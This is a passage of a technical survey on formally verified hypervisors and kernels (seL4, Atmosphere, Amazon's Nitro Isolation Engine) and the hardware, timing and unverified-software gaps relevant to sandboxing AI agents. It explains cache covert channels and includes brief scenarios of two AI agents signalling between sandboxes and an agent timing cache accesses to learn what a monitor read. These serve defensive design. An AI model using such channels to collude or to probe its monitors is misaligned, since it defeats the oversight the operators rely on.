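Dai and colleagues describe a bug from HyperEnclave's development that memory safety wouldn't prevent. An early version created an enclave's page table by copying the top level of the operating system's table. The copied entries pointed to lower-level tables in memory that the operating system controlled, so the operating system could have redirected the enclave's addresses to different memory. The correctness proof requires every table to lie in the hypervisor's own memory, so it would have failed on this code.

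The project took about three person-years for 2,130 lines of Rust, with about nine lines of proof and specification per line of code. Dai and colleagues verified 49 of the 77 functions in the memory module and made small changes to the code to simplify the proofs. They used Rocq to prove noninterference conditions for single steps, but argued only informally that these extend to whole runs. Unverified code could also break the guarantee, so they checked all 105 blocks of unsafe Rust by hand.

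Gordon (2025) also tested how well verification works on existing Rust code, using Verus to prove a key property of a bootloader.

### How they compare with proof-assistant projects

seL4 still has the stronger theorems. Its integrity and confidentiality proofs apply to any configuration that meets their conditions, while Atmosphere's noninterference proof covers one arrangement of containers. For some versions, seL4's proofs also extend to the binary. Hyperkernel's stop at LLVM's intermediate representation and Atmosphere's at the Rust source, so users have to trust the rest of the compilation. CertiKOS goes further than Atmosphere on concurrency, because its proof covers cores that interleave inside the kernel.

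Automatic provers also usually require more trust in the tool, because no small proof-checking kernel like Isabelle's checks the solver's reasoning. Atmosphere's users must trust Verus's translation into formulas and Z3's result that no counterexample exists. An error in either could let a false theorem pass. Nelson and colleagues repeated their check with a version of Z3 from each month over a year and a half, and none found a counterexample. This is mild reassurance, since those versions presumably share most of their code. seL4 also relies partly on a solver, because its binary proof uses Z3.

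Atmosphere also has a larger unverified part than seL4. Its developers trust about 3,000 lines of Rust for hardware and start-up, 172 lines of assembly and around 700 lines of axioms. seL4's unverified assembly and boot code comes to about half as many lines.

Automatic provers make verified code easier to change, as long as the solver still finds a proof. The engineer reruns the check and often has nothing to repair, whereas a proof script may break at steps that depended on the old code. Chen and colleagues were able to start Atmosphere over twice, and one person wrote the third version in four months, reusing about half of the previous code.

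A new version of the solver can also change the result. Hyperkernel's checking time stayed mostly stable across monthly versions of Z3 but sometimes jumped when Z3's search heuristics changed. Updates to Verus have often helped. Yang and colleagues, who collected proof tasks from Atmosphere and other projects to test language models, found many functions that no longer needed their handwritten hints. They left out VeriSMo because it depends on a modified copy of a very old version of Verus.

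## The Nitro Isolation Engine in Amazon's cloud

Amazon's engineers used both a proof assistant and an automatic prover to verify the Nitro Isolation Engine, which keeps customers' virtual machines apart on some of Amazon's newest servers. Most of the proof is in Isabelle/HOL, like seL4's, but they used Verus for some of the code that coordinates processor cores. Anyone with an Amazon account can rent a machine that runs the engine, so it is the most accessible of the verified systems for someone building a sandbox, but it is harder for outsiders to check than seL4 or SeKVM.

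### A small component under the hypervisor

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out virtual machines, called instances, through its EC2 service. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) describes the three parts of the underlying system. Nitro Cards handle networking and storage on separate hardware, a security chip protects the firmware, and the Nitro Hypervisor runs the virtual machines. The hypervisor has no shell or remote login, even for Amazon staff.

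The hypervisor builds on core KVM technology, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Nitro Enclaves*. From 2017 it handled isolation, but it also contained device drivers, business logic and features specific to Amazon. According to Amazon Science, the hypervisor's designers hadn't planned for verification. Amazon's engineers therefore wrote a new component in Rust that only handles isolation, and put it beneath the rest of the hypervisor.

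The design closely resembles SeKVM, which Mulligan names as one of the project's inspirations. The engine corresponds to SeKVM's verified core. The rest of the Nitro Hypervisor still determines which virtual machines to create, what resources they get, when they run and when they move to another server. But it now runs with less privilege and must go through the engine for any operation on a guest's state. The engine controls the stage-2 tables and, according to Saidi, also mediates access to processor registers and I/O devices.

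When a customer starts a virtual machine, the hypervisor picks some memory and asks the engine to map it for the new guest. An attacker who has taken over the hypervisor could propose another customer's page, so the engine has to make the same kind of checks as the toy hypervisor's map call and refuse such a request.

This arrangement is more useful for a sandbox than SeKVM's on an ordinary computer, where the untrusted half can access the host's files. On EC2, the untrusted half belongs to Amazon, and the customer's other data is in other instances, which the engine protects even from the hypervisor.

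### One request and its contract

Amazon Science shows the specification for one case of one request, the standard Arm call PSCI_CPU_ON. A guest kernel starts on one virtual processor and uses this call to turn on the others. In the published case, a virtual processor asks to turn itself on even though it is already running.

The request first has to get through several other error checks. The engine then finds that the target is the caller. A processor that can make a request must already be running, so the engine returns the error code AlreadyOn and leaves everything else as it was. In the notation used for the toy hypervisor, with s for the whole state of the system, this is roughly

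{state = s, earlier checks passed, target = caller} cpu_on(target) {state = s, result = AlreadyOn}.

Amazon's version is a dense block of separation logic because it describes the machine in far more detail and has to record what the earlier checks established. Most of the security value comes from "state = s" on the right, because code that returned the correct error but had already overwritten the processor's saved registers would fail the proof.

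Handling a request to turn on a different processor would require both the engine, which controls the registers that the new processor starts with, and the hypervisor, which schedules it.

### From Rust code to a theorem about guests

The proof covers code written in μRust, a restricted form of Rust that Amazon's engineers defined inside Isabelle/HOL. μRust leaves out advanced features such as traits and dynamic dispatch. With dynamic dispatch, a program picks which function to call as it runs, so a proof would have to cover every function the program might call.

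Amazon's engineers used a "shallow embedding", which defines the meaning of each piece of μRust directly in Isabelle's logic. The alternative, a deep embedding, stores the program as a syntax tree and defines an interpreter for it. With a shallow embedding, the engineers can apply Isabelle's existing proof tools to the program more or less directly. They also configured Isabelle's parser to read a large fragment of Rust, so the code in the proof looks like Rust.

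Mulder, Mulligan and colleagues released the embedding as part of AutoCorrode, an open-source library (*AutoCorrode software verification framework for Isabelle/HOL*, 2025). They model a program as a computation that can call functions, raise exceptions, or pause to request something from its environment. They think the same model would probably suit other imperative languages.

Each function gets a contract with a precondition and a postcondition, and AutoCorrode computes weakest preconditions to check the code against it. A made-up example shows how this catches a bug. The hypervisor passes a start address a and a length n, and the engine computes a + n to find where the region ends. An attacker who controls the hypervisor sends a = 2⁶⁴ − 4,096 and n = 8,192. In 64-bit arithmetic that wraps around, the sum is 4,096, which could easily pass a check that the region ends below some limit.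 But the weakest precondition of the addition includes

a + n < 2⁶⁴.

The contract can't assume this, because the untrusted hypervisor may send any numbers. The proof cannot be completed until someone adds a check before the addition.

The contracts also require the code to finish without a runtime error, which matters even though it has nothing to do with secrets. For example, a Rust program stops if it "unwraps" an optional value that is empty. An ordinary application would crash and restart, but every guest on the server depends on this component, so the same mistake could let one customer take down the others.

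According to Amazon Science, Isabelle can't find such proofs entirely on its own because full automation isn't available for higher-order logic, the language Isabelle/HOL uses. Amazon's engineers chose Isabelle/HOL as a compromise between expressiveness and automation, since Lean and Rocq have more expressive languages. They wrote their own automation for separation logic and also used Isabelle's tools, which can send a goal to external provers or look for counterexamples to false claims. Wilson says they proved each module separately and then combined the results.

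The contracts contain too much detail for a security proof, so Amazon's engineers wrote a more abstract specification, in which each hypercall is one indivisible transition, and connected it to the contracts by refinement. They proved that this specification guarantees integrity, and also confidentiality except for information a guest is allowed to release.

Chong and colleagues describe the observer in the confidentiality theorem as "expansive". Defining the observer broadly strengthens the theorem, although it is weakened by the exceptions, some of which are unavoidable. For example, the hypervisor could hardly schedule a second virtual processor without detecting that the guest had turned it on.

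### Locks in other tools

These servers use Graviton5, an Arm processor with 192 cores, so the engine may be called by many cores at once. Treating a hypercall as indivisible is valid only if the locks work.

Amazon's engineers verified the locks outside the main proof. Mulligan lists ticket locks, mutexes (locks that admit one core at a time) and rendezvous barriers, which make each core wait until the others have reached the same point. The engineers used Verus and Iris, a separation logic for concurrent programs that runs in Rocq. *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus* (Parno, 2026) also reports that Amazon uses Verus on key components of the engine.

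This is a sensible division of labour, because Iris already supports reasoning about concurrent code. But Isabelle, Rocq and Verus don't check each other's theorems. Unless Amazon has built a formal link, a person has to confirm that the other tools proved what the Isabelle proof assumes about a lock. CertiKOS avoided this problem by verifying its ticket lock in the same framework as the kernel above it.

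A reviewer of Amazon's proof would also look for an argument that it holds under Arm's relaxed memory model. The SeKVM researchers needed a second paper to show that a proof in a simpler memory model still held on Arm hardware. In June 2026, Amazon Science promised to explain its reasoning about concurrent code in a later post.

### What the proof covers

Mulligan put the models and proofs at about 260,000 lines in December 2025, and Chong and colleagues put them at about 330,000 in 2026, an increase of 27%. Much of this is specification, including a model of the Graviton5 architecture. Neither source gives the size of the engine's Rust code, so its ratio of proof to code can't be compared with seL4's 24 lines of proof per line of C.

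Mulligan's announcement said that the engine "behaves as specified for all operations". Chong and colleagues repeat the phrase "all operations" but then give a list that is a good deal shorter than that:

| Part of the engine | In the proof in 2026? |
|---|---|
| Core hypercalls for managing virtual machines | yes |
| Guest power management | yes |
| Utility hypercalls | "various" ones |
| Handling of data, instruction and asynchronous aborts | a subset |
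| PCI device management | not yet |
| Virtual interrupt controller | not yet |

Saidi's wording at the June launch fits the list. He wrote that the verification covers the hypercalls for bringing up, running and tearing down a virtual machine, and that Amazon will extend it to all the major components that affect security. The list is a better guide than the phrase "all operations", which probably means all the operations Amazon had modelled.

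A hostile guest can reach the gaps. On Arm, a data abort is the exception that occurs when a program tries to access memory it can't, for example because the stage-2 tables have no entry for the address. An instruction abort is the equivalent for fetching code, and an asynchronous abort reports an error that the processor can't tie to a particular instruction. Malware can cause data aborts at any time by reading unmapped addresses. Every guest also needs interrupts, and on most cloud machines the guest's disk and network card appear as PCI devices.

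These gaps matter more than their share of the code suggests. Saidi says the guarantee holds for any sequence of events "covered by the verification". If an unverified abort handler corrupted an ownership record, the verified hypercalls would start from a state that the proof rules out, and they might do anything. This doesn't mean that such a bug exists, but the evidence for the unverified parts is good engineering rather than a proof. The handlers are written in Rust, and Amazon tests the engine with methods that include Kani, a tool that checks all of a program's executions up to a fixed bound.

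### What Amazon assumes

Amazon has published a white paper on the proof's scope and assumptions, which include a correct Rust compiler and correct hardware.

The proofs here depend more on the compiler than those for the best-covered versions of seL4, where translation validation checks the finished binary. They also assume that the μRust definitions give the code the same meaning as the compiler does, and that the processor model matches the chip. Amazon's engineers used Isabelle to turn specifications into runnable programs for conformance tests, which compare a model with the system it describes. These tests are a good way to find mistakes in a model, but they can't show that none remain.

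None of the four properties Saidi lists concerns timing. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* describes a separate defence, which limits how much customers share critical system resources.

### Who has checked it

Isabelle has checked the proof, but people have to judge whether the theorem means what Amazon's customers think it means. So far, nearly everyone who has examined it closely works on the project. They are well qualified; Chong's co-authors include Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle.

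Wilson's slides list the 2026 white paper and a 2023 review by the security company NCC Group under the heading "Independent Validation of Our Claims", along with an earlier design paper and AWS's terms of service. Neither the white paper nor the NCC Group review is an independent check of the proof. The white paper is Amazon's own. NCC Group is independent, but its review is older than the engine and addressed different claims. According to AWS, these include that nobody at Amazon can use an administrative interface without authentication, that all such use is logged, and that servers run only signed software.

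Outsiders can inspect some of the work. The definition of μRust and the separation logic are public in AutoCorrode. At PLDI 2026, a programming-languages conference, Amazon's engineers ran a tutorial in which participants worked through examples from the engine's proof, with an hour on confidentiality. Most companies share less about their security-critical code, but a tutorial example doesn't show which parts of the engine the actual theorem leaves out.

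Saidi wrote in June 2026 that Amazon planned to make the source code and proofs available to third parties for inspection. If this happens, a reviewer could recheck the proofs in Isabelle and read the definitions of the observer and the permitted flows. "Third parties" could mean anyone or a few chosen auditors under contract. The seL4 and SeKVM proofs are already public, so for now relying on the Nitro Isolation Engine requires more trust in its developer than relying on either of those systems.

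### Is it the first verified cloud hypervisor?

The proof covers only part of the Nitro Isolation Engine, not the whole Nitro Hypervisor. Saidi's description of Nitro as "the first formally verified cloud hypervisor", which Techzine's *AWS Graviton5 available via M9g and M9gd instances* reports as AWS's own positioning, is therefore too strong if read literally. Chong and colleagues more carefully call the engine "a production hypervisor component".

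The claim to be first is better supported. SeKVM had a comparable isolation theorem years earlier, but it was a research system, and the proofs about the commercial hypervisors Hyper-V and HyperEnclave were only partial. Help Net Security's *NOVA microhypervisor brings AMD DMA isolation to shared AI infrastructure* (2026) describes another candidate, the open-source NOVA. Its developers at BlueRock keep a formal specification and proofs on a separate branch of the code and promote it for shared AI systems, but the project is still experimental.

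Amazon can fairly claim to run the first commercial cloud in which a machine-checked proof covers the core operations that isolate virtual machines, though this claim is narrower than the slogan.

### Which machines have it

The engine became generally available in June 2026 on M9g and M9gd, the first instance types with Graviton5 processors. Techzine lists Northern Virginia, Ohio, Oregon and Frankfurt as the launch regions. Customers don't have to turn the engine on, and Saidi says it is present on all Graviton5-based instances. That doesn't include instances with Intel, AMD or older Graviton processors.

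M9g is a general-purpose machine without AI accelerators, but many AI sandboxes don't need them. An agent's language model usually runs elsewhere, so the sandbox only has to run the agent's commands, compile its code and store its files. If a company puts each agent in its own M9g instance, the Nitro Isolation Engine isolates the agents from one another.

Many products put several sandboxes in one instance because that is cheaper. AWS launched one such product, Nitro Sandboxes, in November 2026. According to InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026), it runs each workload in a Firecracker microVM with a separate kernel and allows up to five sandboxes per virtual processor. Although the product shares the Nitro name, the Nitro Isolation Engine's theorem covers the isolation between two sandboxes only if each is a separate guest of the engine. If both are microVMs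 inside the same instance, Firecracker and the kernel under it separate them from each other, and the engine only isolates them from other instances.

Amazon has announced the engine only for Graviton5 instances, not for the GPU and Trainium instances that run large AI models (Trainium is Amazon's own AI chip). Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* that AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, gave "enhanced security through Nitro" as a reason to rent Nvidia GPUs from the company at its conference in December 2026. But all modern EC2 instances use the Nitro System, and most predate the engine, so that phrase doesn't imply a proof.

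PCQuest's *AWS re:Invent 2026* describes new Graviton5 instances as supporting the accelerators announced at the same event, which include a 72-GPU Nvidia system. If Amazon pairs Graviton5 with accelerators in one instance, the engine could control access to them. The current proof would not show whether it does so correctly, because GPUs normally attach to a server as PCI devices, and PCI device management is among the parts Amazon has yet to verify.

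## Hardware and timing assumptions beneath the proof

Amazon's proof and the proofs of seL4, SeKVM and Atmosphere all assume correct hardware. Each proof applies to a model of the processor that describes the registers, the memory and what every instruction does to them. The model follows the instruction-set architecture (ISA), the specification that chip makers give to programmers. Heiser notes that the ISA deliberately leaves out timing, so a fast chip and a slow one can both conform to it. The kernel models also leave out or simplify parts that give chips much of their speed, such as caches, which keep copies of recently used data close to the processor, and branch predictors, which guess what a program will do next.

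### A message through the cache

Data from a given address can occupy only certain slots in a cache, so pages that belong to different guests may compete for the same slot. Suppose A's page 0 and B's page 1 in the toy hypervisor compete this way, and the two guests take turns on one core. A reads its page, which puts A's data in the slot. Then B runs. To send a 1, B reads its page, which pushes A's data out. To send a 0, B leaves the page alone. When A runs again, it times a read of page 0. A slow read means 1 and a fast read means 0.

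B doesn't have to cooperate. If its code reads page 1 only when a certain bit of an encryption key is 1, A learns that bit.

The noninterference theorem is still true in this situation. A's view consists of its table and the contents of its pages, and both are the same whether or not B read page 1. To detect the leak, the model would need two more parts: a clock, and a record cache(k) of the address whose data is in slot k. When A reads address x, which belongs in slot k, the clock might advance by

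4 cycles if cache(k) = x, and 200 cycles otherwise.

If A can read the clock, A's view must include the clock. Suppose B's turn lasts equally long in two runs but B's secret differs. A's views are equal before A's read, but their clock values differ by 196 cycles after it, so the step-by-step condition for noninterference fails.

*From Colocation to Exfiltration* (Zhao, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) shows that such attacks can leak information between tenants on Google Cloud Run, a public service, although cloud vendors have doubted that they are practical. An attacker has to get onto the victim's server and then pick out the signal from the noise of other programs, and the paper develops techniques for each step. Two AI agents trying to communicate between sandboxes would have an easier task, because the sender could repeat its message until the receiver got it.

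### Faulty chips and flipped bits

For some versions of seL4, the proof reaches the binary and a formal specification of the instruction set. Heiser writes that nothing below that level guarantees that the processor follows its specification. If a chip skipped the stage-2 check after some rare combination of instructions, a guest could read another's memory even if every line of the hypervisor were correct.

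The proofs also assume that memory keeps its contents until something writes to it. Rowhammer, in which repeated reads flip bits in neighbouring rows of memory, breaks this assumption. Suppose B's stage-2 table has an entry for page 2, which is 10 in binary. If the 1 flips to 0, the entry points to page 0, which belongs to A. The ownership invariant is now false, although no hypercall ran and the code executed correctly.

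Heiser mentions Rowhammer, irradiation and overclocking as ways to make hardware malfunction. Rowhammer is the most worrying for a sandbox because a guest can always read its own memory, whereas it normally cannot irradiate or overclock the server.

### Guesses that leave traces

When a program reaches a test whose data hasn't arrived yet, the processor predicts the outcome and carries on. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the results, but the changes to the cache remain. Spectre attacks, which became public in January 2018, recover secrets from these changes.

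Speculative execution undermines the checks that kernel proofs rely on. A hypervisor might check that an index supplied by a guest is in range before using it to look up a table entry. The proof shows that the lookup never happens if the check fails. But the processor may still do the lookup speculatively, and the trace it leaves can depend on data the guest isn't allowed to read. This doesn't violate the ISA, because the registers and memory end up with the correct values.

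Chip makers and software developers have added many defences since 2018, and researchers keep finding ways around them. VUSec, a security research group in Amsterdam, combined two flaws from 2018 that cloud providers had already mitigated. The resulting attack, L1TF Reloaded, leaked a web server's cryptographic key from another virtual machine on Google Cloud within hours. The researchers rented whole servers, so only their own virtual machines were at risk. Security Affairs' *$150K awarded for L1TF Reloaded exploit that bypasses cloud mitigations* reports that two standard defences, cache clearing and core scheduling, didn't stop the attack. Core scheduling keeps virtual machines in different trust groups from using the same core at the same time.

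The same attack was much less successful on AWS. SC Media's *Public clouds threatened by old vulnerabilities* reports that it exposed only non-sensitive data about the host. Amazon's extra protections keep guests' data out of the memory that the host's kernel normally has mapped, so much less data is within reach of speculative execution. This seems more durable than fixing risky code piece by piece, because L1TF Reloaded used code that developers had considered fairly harmless. A functional-correctness proof wouldn't have flagged that code either, since it computes the right results.

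VUSec's *Training Solo* describes branch-prediction flaws in Intel processors that break guest isolation. One let the researchers read a hypervisor's memory at 8.5 kilobytes per second, fast enough to copy a 256-bit key in about 4 milliseconds. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35979* (2026), a May entry in a Spanish vulnerability database, describes another Intel flaw, in which shared predictor state can expose data while a guest runs. It rates the severity as medium and the attack as highly complex.

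Another finding, VMScape, affects virtual machine monitors (VMMs). Processors don't fully separate the branch predictions of guests and hosts, according to the research paper's abstract in Semiconductor Engineering's *New Spectre Branch Target Injection, Spectre-BTI, Attack Primitives On CPUs (ETH Zurich)*. According to Intel's *More Information on VMSCAPE* (2025), this puts at risk the part of the hypervisor that runs as an ordinary Linux process, such as QEMU, and Linux now has a fix. A small verified core doesn't prevent this kind of leak, since the VMM is outside the core and still uses the same processor.

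Two attacks from August 2026 crossed other boundaries. The Hacker News' *Side-Channel Attack* reports that MIT researchers used an ordinary program to read Linux kernel memory at 5.47 bytes per second on an AMD machine, with every default defence against one variant of Spectre switched on. In *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service*, Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues (2026) leaked a login token between two of their own programs on Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs thousands of customers' programs in one process. Cloudflare had restricted the clocks available to those programs, but the attack still reached 12 bits per second. At that rate, leaking a 256-bit key would take about 21 seconds, compared with more than two hours for the best earlier attack on the service. Cloudflare has since mitigated the attack and found no sign that anyone had used it. The result is weak evidence about virtual machines,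 which don't share a process, but it is a reason not to rely on coarse clocks to stop timing attacks.

### Devices and firmware

The proofs need an IOMMU to restrict network cards and other devices that write to memory directly. Software must fill in the IOMMU's tables correctly, which a proof can cover. Hyperkernel reports finding a mistake in this step. The proofs assume that the hardware then enforces the tables.

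The seL4 Foundation's 2026 summit abstracts list "a clean model for IOMMU support" among the work in progress at UNSW. Systems built on seL4 already depend on IOMMUs. Heiser explains that LionsOS can run an old Linux driver in its own virtual machine while the IOMMU limits which memory the device can reach. A compromised driver then can't use its device to overwrite the rest of the system, provided the IOMMU works as intended.

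Firmware, the software that a manufacturer builds into a machine, runs before the kernel, and on many servers it keeps running afterwards with more privilege than the hypervisor. On Arm processors it runs at EL3, above the hypervisor's EL2, and on x86 processors it runs in system management mode. Malicious firmware with this privilege could change a guest's stage-2 tables regardless of what has been proved about the hypervisor. *Core slicing* (Zhou, Shan and colleagues, 2023) recommends moving such firmware to a separate management core.

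Customers may also depend on firmware to find out what software is running. A proof covers one particular kernel, and a customer who rents a remote machine can't check directly whether that kernel started. Some processors can produce a signed report of the software they loaded, called attestation. In November 2026, The Hacker News reported an attack called Mior on virtual machines protected by AMD's SEV-SNP. An attacker who controls the hypervisor and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server, can read and change a protected virtual machine's memory and fake its attestation report. AMD has developed a fix and planned to give server makers the platform firmware in December. For most AI sandboxes, the guest is a bigger concern than the host, but a customer who relies on attestation has to trust the firmware behind it.

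### Time protection in seL4

Operating systems use memory protection to control which data a program can access. Heiser's group wants seL4 to offer time protection as well, so that one program's activity doesn't affect how long another's operations take. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes three measures for time protection.

The kernel partitions the caches outside the core. A page's address determines its colour, which is the part of such a cache that its data can occupy. In a cache with four colours, pages 0, 4 and 8 might share one part and pages 1, 5 and 9 another. If guest A gets pages of one colour and guest B gets pages of another, neither can push out the other's data. However, each guest can use only its share of the cache and only the pages that match its colours.

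The small caches and other hidden state inside the core are harder to divide, so the kernel flushes them when it switches between guests. Flushing means overwriting them with fixed content, so that the next guest finds the same state whatever the last one did.

The flush itself can leak information, because it takes longer if the last guest left more changed data to write back to memory. The kernel therefore pads the switch by waiting until a fixed time has passed. If switches took between 10 and 50 microseconds, for example, the next guest would always start 50 microseconds after the switch began. The padding must cover the slowest possible case, so it depends on reliable upper limits for how long instructions take. The UNSW group is working on such limits for RISC-V.

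The kernel's own code and data also leave traces in the cache. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) describes an experimental version of seL4 from 2019 that addresses this by giving each partition its own copy of the kernel. None of these measures helps if two guests run on the same core simultaneously, as some processors allow, because there is no switch at which to flush. The operator has to prevent this separately.

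The group tested time protection on Arm and x86 processors and later ported it to RISC-V with extra hardware support. The proof is less advanced. It builds on seL4's existing confidentiality theorem, which already requires the scheduler to give each domain fixed time slots in a fixed order. In 2023 the researchers defined what time protection means for an operating-system kernel. In July 2026, Sison reported that the proof for seL4's abstract specification was still in progress. One missing part is a proof that the kernel's references to its objects never lead outside a fixed set of addresses, which matters because every address the kernel touches can leave a trace in the cache. Refinement would then extend the result to the C code.

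No version of seL4 therefore has a complete proof of time protection, either for the specification or for the C code. However, Sison says in the summit abstracts that a new approach has eliminated the main reason earlier attempts kept breaking seL4's existing correctness proofs.

### Making one-way communication one-way

Strict isolation is too limiting for many systems. Suppose an AI agent writes a log to a shared page that a monitoring program reads, and the monitor must not reveal anything to the agent. Memory permissions can stop the monitor from writing to the page, but not from changing the cache when it reads. If the monitor's reads push some of the page's data out of the shared part of the cache, the agent can detect this by timing its own accesses, and might learn which parts of the log the monitor examined. A 4,096-byte page contains 64 cache lines of the usual 64 bytes, each of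 which could carry a signal. Sison points out that giving the reader write access so that it can wipe the page doesn't help, because wiping also affects timing.

The remedy is to flush only the part of the cache that both programs use. In 2025, Varun Sethu, a student at UNSW, tried several ways to solve the problem in software. Copying the data between unshared pages was slow, and reserving cache colours for shared memory wasted space. He also tried to push out the old data by loading other data, but this still leaked information, and verifying it would require a model of how the cache chooses what to replace.

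The group has since turned to Cheshire, an open-source RISC-V platform with a cache that software can repartition while the system runs. It can flush a single partition, and the researchers are adding the necessary padding. They haven't yet verified that these communication mechanisms enforce time protection.

### Giving each guest its own cores

Zhou and colleagues think processors are so complicated that reasoning about isolation within a core is practically impossible. Their alternative, core slicing, gives each guest whole cores, a fixed share of memory and its own virtual devices for as long as it runs. The guest's cores run no hypervisor and use no stage-2 translation, so the guest can run at the highest privilege level.

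New hardware has to enforce the boundaries. Before the guest starts, a small trusted loader writes the permitted memory ranges into filter registers on each core and locks them. Nothing running on the core can change the registers until a reset. Only a manager on a separate core can trigger the reset, and the loader takes control again afterward. As in SeKVM, untrusted software can propose how to divide the machine, while a small trusted part checks that the shares don't overlap. The prototype's trusted software has 4,826 lines. Zhou and colleagues kept it small so that it could be formally verified, but they haven't verified it.

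This suits ordinary cloud machines quite well. Amazon and Microsoft already give most rented virtual machines whole cores and a fixed amount of memory. In the team's tests, guests in slices ran about as fast as on bare hardware, whereas virtual machines were 10% slower at analysing a graph and 12% slower at serving a database. Slices need contiguous memory, which could be hard to find on a server where guests come and go. Zhou and colleagues replayed more than 750,000 start and stop events from a Microsoft Azure cluster and found that fragmentation would have kept fewer than 0.3% of the virtual machines from starting. With three memory ranges per slice, there were no failures.

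Core slicing is less suitable for AI sandboxes that run in large numbers or for short periods. Zhou and colleagues concede that it may be a poor fit for serverless computing and very small instances. A server with 192 cores could hold at most 192 slices. If each core counts as one virtual processor, the same server could hold 960 sandboxes at the highest density Amazon allows for Nitro Sandboxes. An agent also spends much of its time waiting for its language model, which would leave its core idle. Operators would also lose live migration, which moves a running guest to another server.

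The hardware was also incomplete. The RISC-V prototype used existing memory-protection registers, but its board couldn't reset one core at a time. The x86 prototype was used to measure performance and provided no isolation. Adding the missing features would probably take little extra hardware, since doubling the number of protection registers in a small RISC-V design took only 3% more hardware resources.

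Even with dedicated cores, guests share the memory and some caches. On the RISC-V board, another guest that constantly used the shared cache slowed one program by almost 50%. Dividing the cache reduced the slowdown to less than 5%. The remaining slowdown came from competition for the memory controller, and this competition could presumably still carry a weak signal between guests. Power side channels, Rowhammer and some speculative leaks between Intel cores also remain possible.

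### How far processor verification has come

Verifying the processor could turn some of these assumptions into theorems. Proving that a chip follows its ISA wouldn't be enough, because a chip vulnerable to Spectre can still follow its ISA. To exclude timing leaks, the specification must include time, as the cycle-by-cycle specifications in *Granite* do. Time protection also needs a guarantee, absent from ordinary ISAs, that a flush resets all hidden state.

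Processor verification hasn't reached the machines that run verified kernels today. The seL4 Foundation's summit abstracts describe related work on Serengeti, an open-source RISC-V chip design from UNSW. Liam Murphy and his colleagues derive specifications of the chip's devices from its Verilog code, the description engineers use to build the hardware. This also establishes that the devices have no faults. Such specifications usually come from datasheets, which Murphy says are often wrong or incomplete.

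The Serengeti work covers the kind of devices that drivers control, but not the processor core with its caches and branch predictor. It also requires access to the hardware design. Most cloud servers use x86 or Arm processors whose makers keep their designs secret, so outside researchers can't apply the same approach to them.

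## Unverified software around a verified kernel

A verified kernel is only a small part of a sandbox. The sandbox also needs device drivers, a virtual machine monitor (VMM), a program that allocates memory, and software to start and stop guests. Little of this software is verified. Some faults in it harm only one guest, but others can expose one guest's data to another even if the kernel works exactly as proved.

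### What AI sandboxes run on in 2026

Developers who sandbox an AI agent mostly choose a container, a user-space kernel or a small virtual machine. Containers have the weakest evidence of security because they depend on the host's Linux kernel, which nobody has verified as a whole.

gVisor, Google's sandbox for containers, adds a user-space kernel. This program runs as an ordinary process and handles system calls for the container, so far fewer requests reach the host's kernel. Google wrote it in Go, a language that prevents most memory errors. That removes a large class of bugs, but gVisor appears to have no published proof of isolation, and the host's kernel still has to confine the gVisor process.

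Some deployments combine several of these layers. *Rethinking the confidential cloud through a unified low-level abstraction for composable isolation* (Ghosn, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a cloud service that runs a language model. A confidential virtual machine protects the users' prompts from the provider's hypervisor, a monitor inside the virtual machine protects their keys from the guest's operating system, and gVisor contains the software that runs the model. Each layer stops one kind of attack but adds more code to trust. Ghosn and colleagues propose replacing all three with a single monitor, Tyche, which records what memory each party has to itself and what it shares. Engineers would then have one program to verify instead of three. In the paper's test, a language model ran about 2% slower under Tyche than on plain Linux.

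Firecracker, Amazon's VMM for small virtual machines, has machine-checked proofs about some of its code. Its developers use Kani, the bounded model checker that Amazon also runs on the Nitro Isolation Engine. An engineer writes a harness, a short test that leaves some inputs unspecified, and Kani searches for input values that would crash the program or break a stated condition. To keep the search finite, the engineer often limits the size of the inputs, so a proof for requests of up to four pieces does not cover a request of five.

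In Kani (2022), the tool's developers use it to prove that Firecracker's code for reading a guest's disk requests, which may be malicious, follows one simple rule of virtio, a standard interface for virtual devices. According to Kani (2023), by August 2023 the Firecracker team was running 27 harnesses on every code change, which took about 15 minutes. These harnesses deal with the virtio code and the limits on each guest's disk and network traffic.

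AWS reports that Kani found five bugs in the traffic limits. The worst let a guest exceed its bandwidth by up to 0.01%. Kani also found that a guest could crash Firecracker during boot by placing a virtio queue, the memory through which it passes requests, so that it partly overlapped the addresses reserved for device registers. Errors like this are easy to make. If the queue starts at address a and has length n, and the reserved range starts at m and has length k, they overlap exactly when

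a < m + k and m < a + n.

A check that only tests whether address a is in the reserved range would accept a queue that starts just below m and extends into that range. Testers may never try such an address, but a solver will find it if the harness specifies the right condition.

Bounded checking doesn't suit all code. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* recommends it for straightforward code that makes little use of the heap, and separation logic for data structures full of pointers. Firecracker's harnesses check individual components, so they don't prove that a guest can't escape. That proof would have to include KVM and the host's Linux kernel.

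### What a server on seL4 would need

Replacing Linux and KVM with seL4 would give the sandbox a formally verified kernel, but developers would have to supply the rest of the software. Whether they also have to verify a given program depends largely on its capabilities. The kernel confines a program that holds capabilities for only one guest's resources, so the program can harm only that guest. The operator has to trust any program that handles several guests' data or decides who gets which capabilities.

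The table assumes a version of seL4 with the integrity and confidentiality proofs, and an IOMMU that works and has the right settings.

| Part | State in 2026 | What a faulty or hostile version could do |
|---|---|---|
| Boot handover | unverified | defeat all isolation |
| Resource manager, fixed layout | verified initialiser | defeat all isolation if the layout is wrong |
| Resource manager, guests that come and go | unverified prototype | defeat all isolation |
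| Orchestration | unverified prototype | depends on the rights it holds |
| Virtual machine monitor | unverified | harm its own guest |
| Network driver | verified for one older type of device, others in progress | misuse network buffers or stop traffic |
| Storage driver | in progress for small devices | return wrong data or stop the disk |
| Virtualisers, which share a device between guests | in progress | mix up guests' data |
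| Network and file-system libraries | mostly unverified | harm the program that uses them |
| Accelerator driver | unverified | depends on whether guests share the device |

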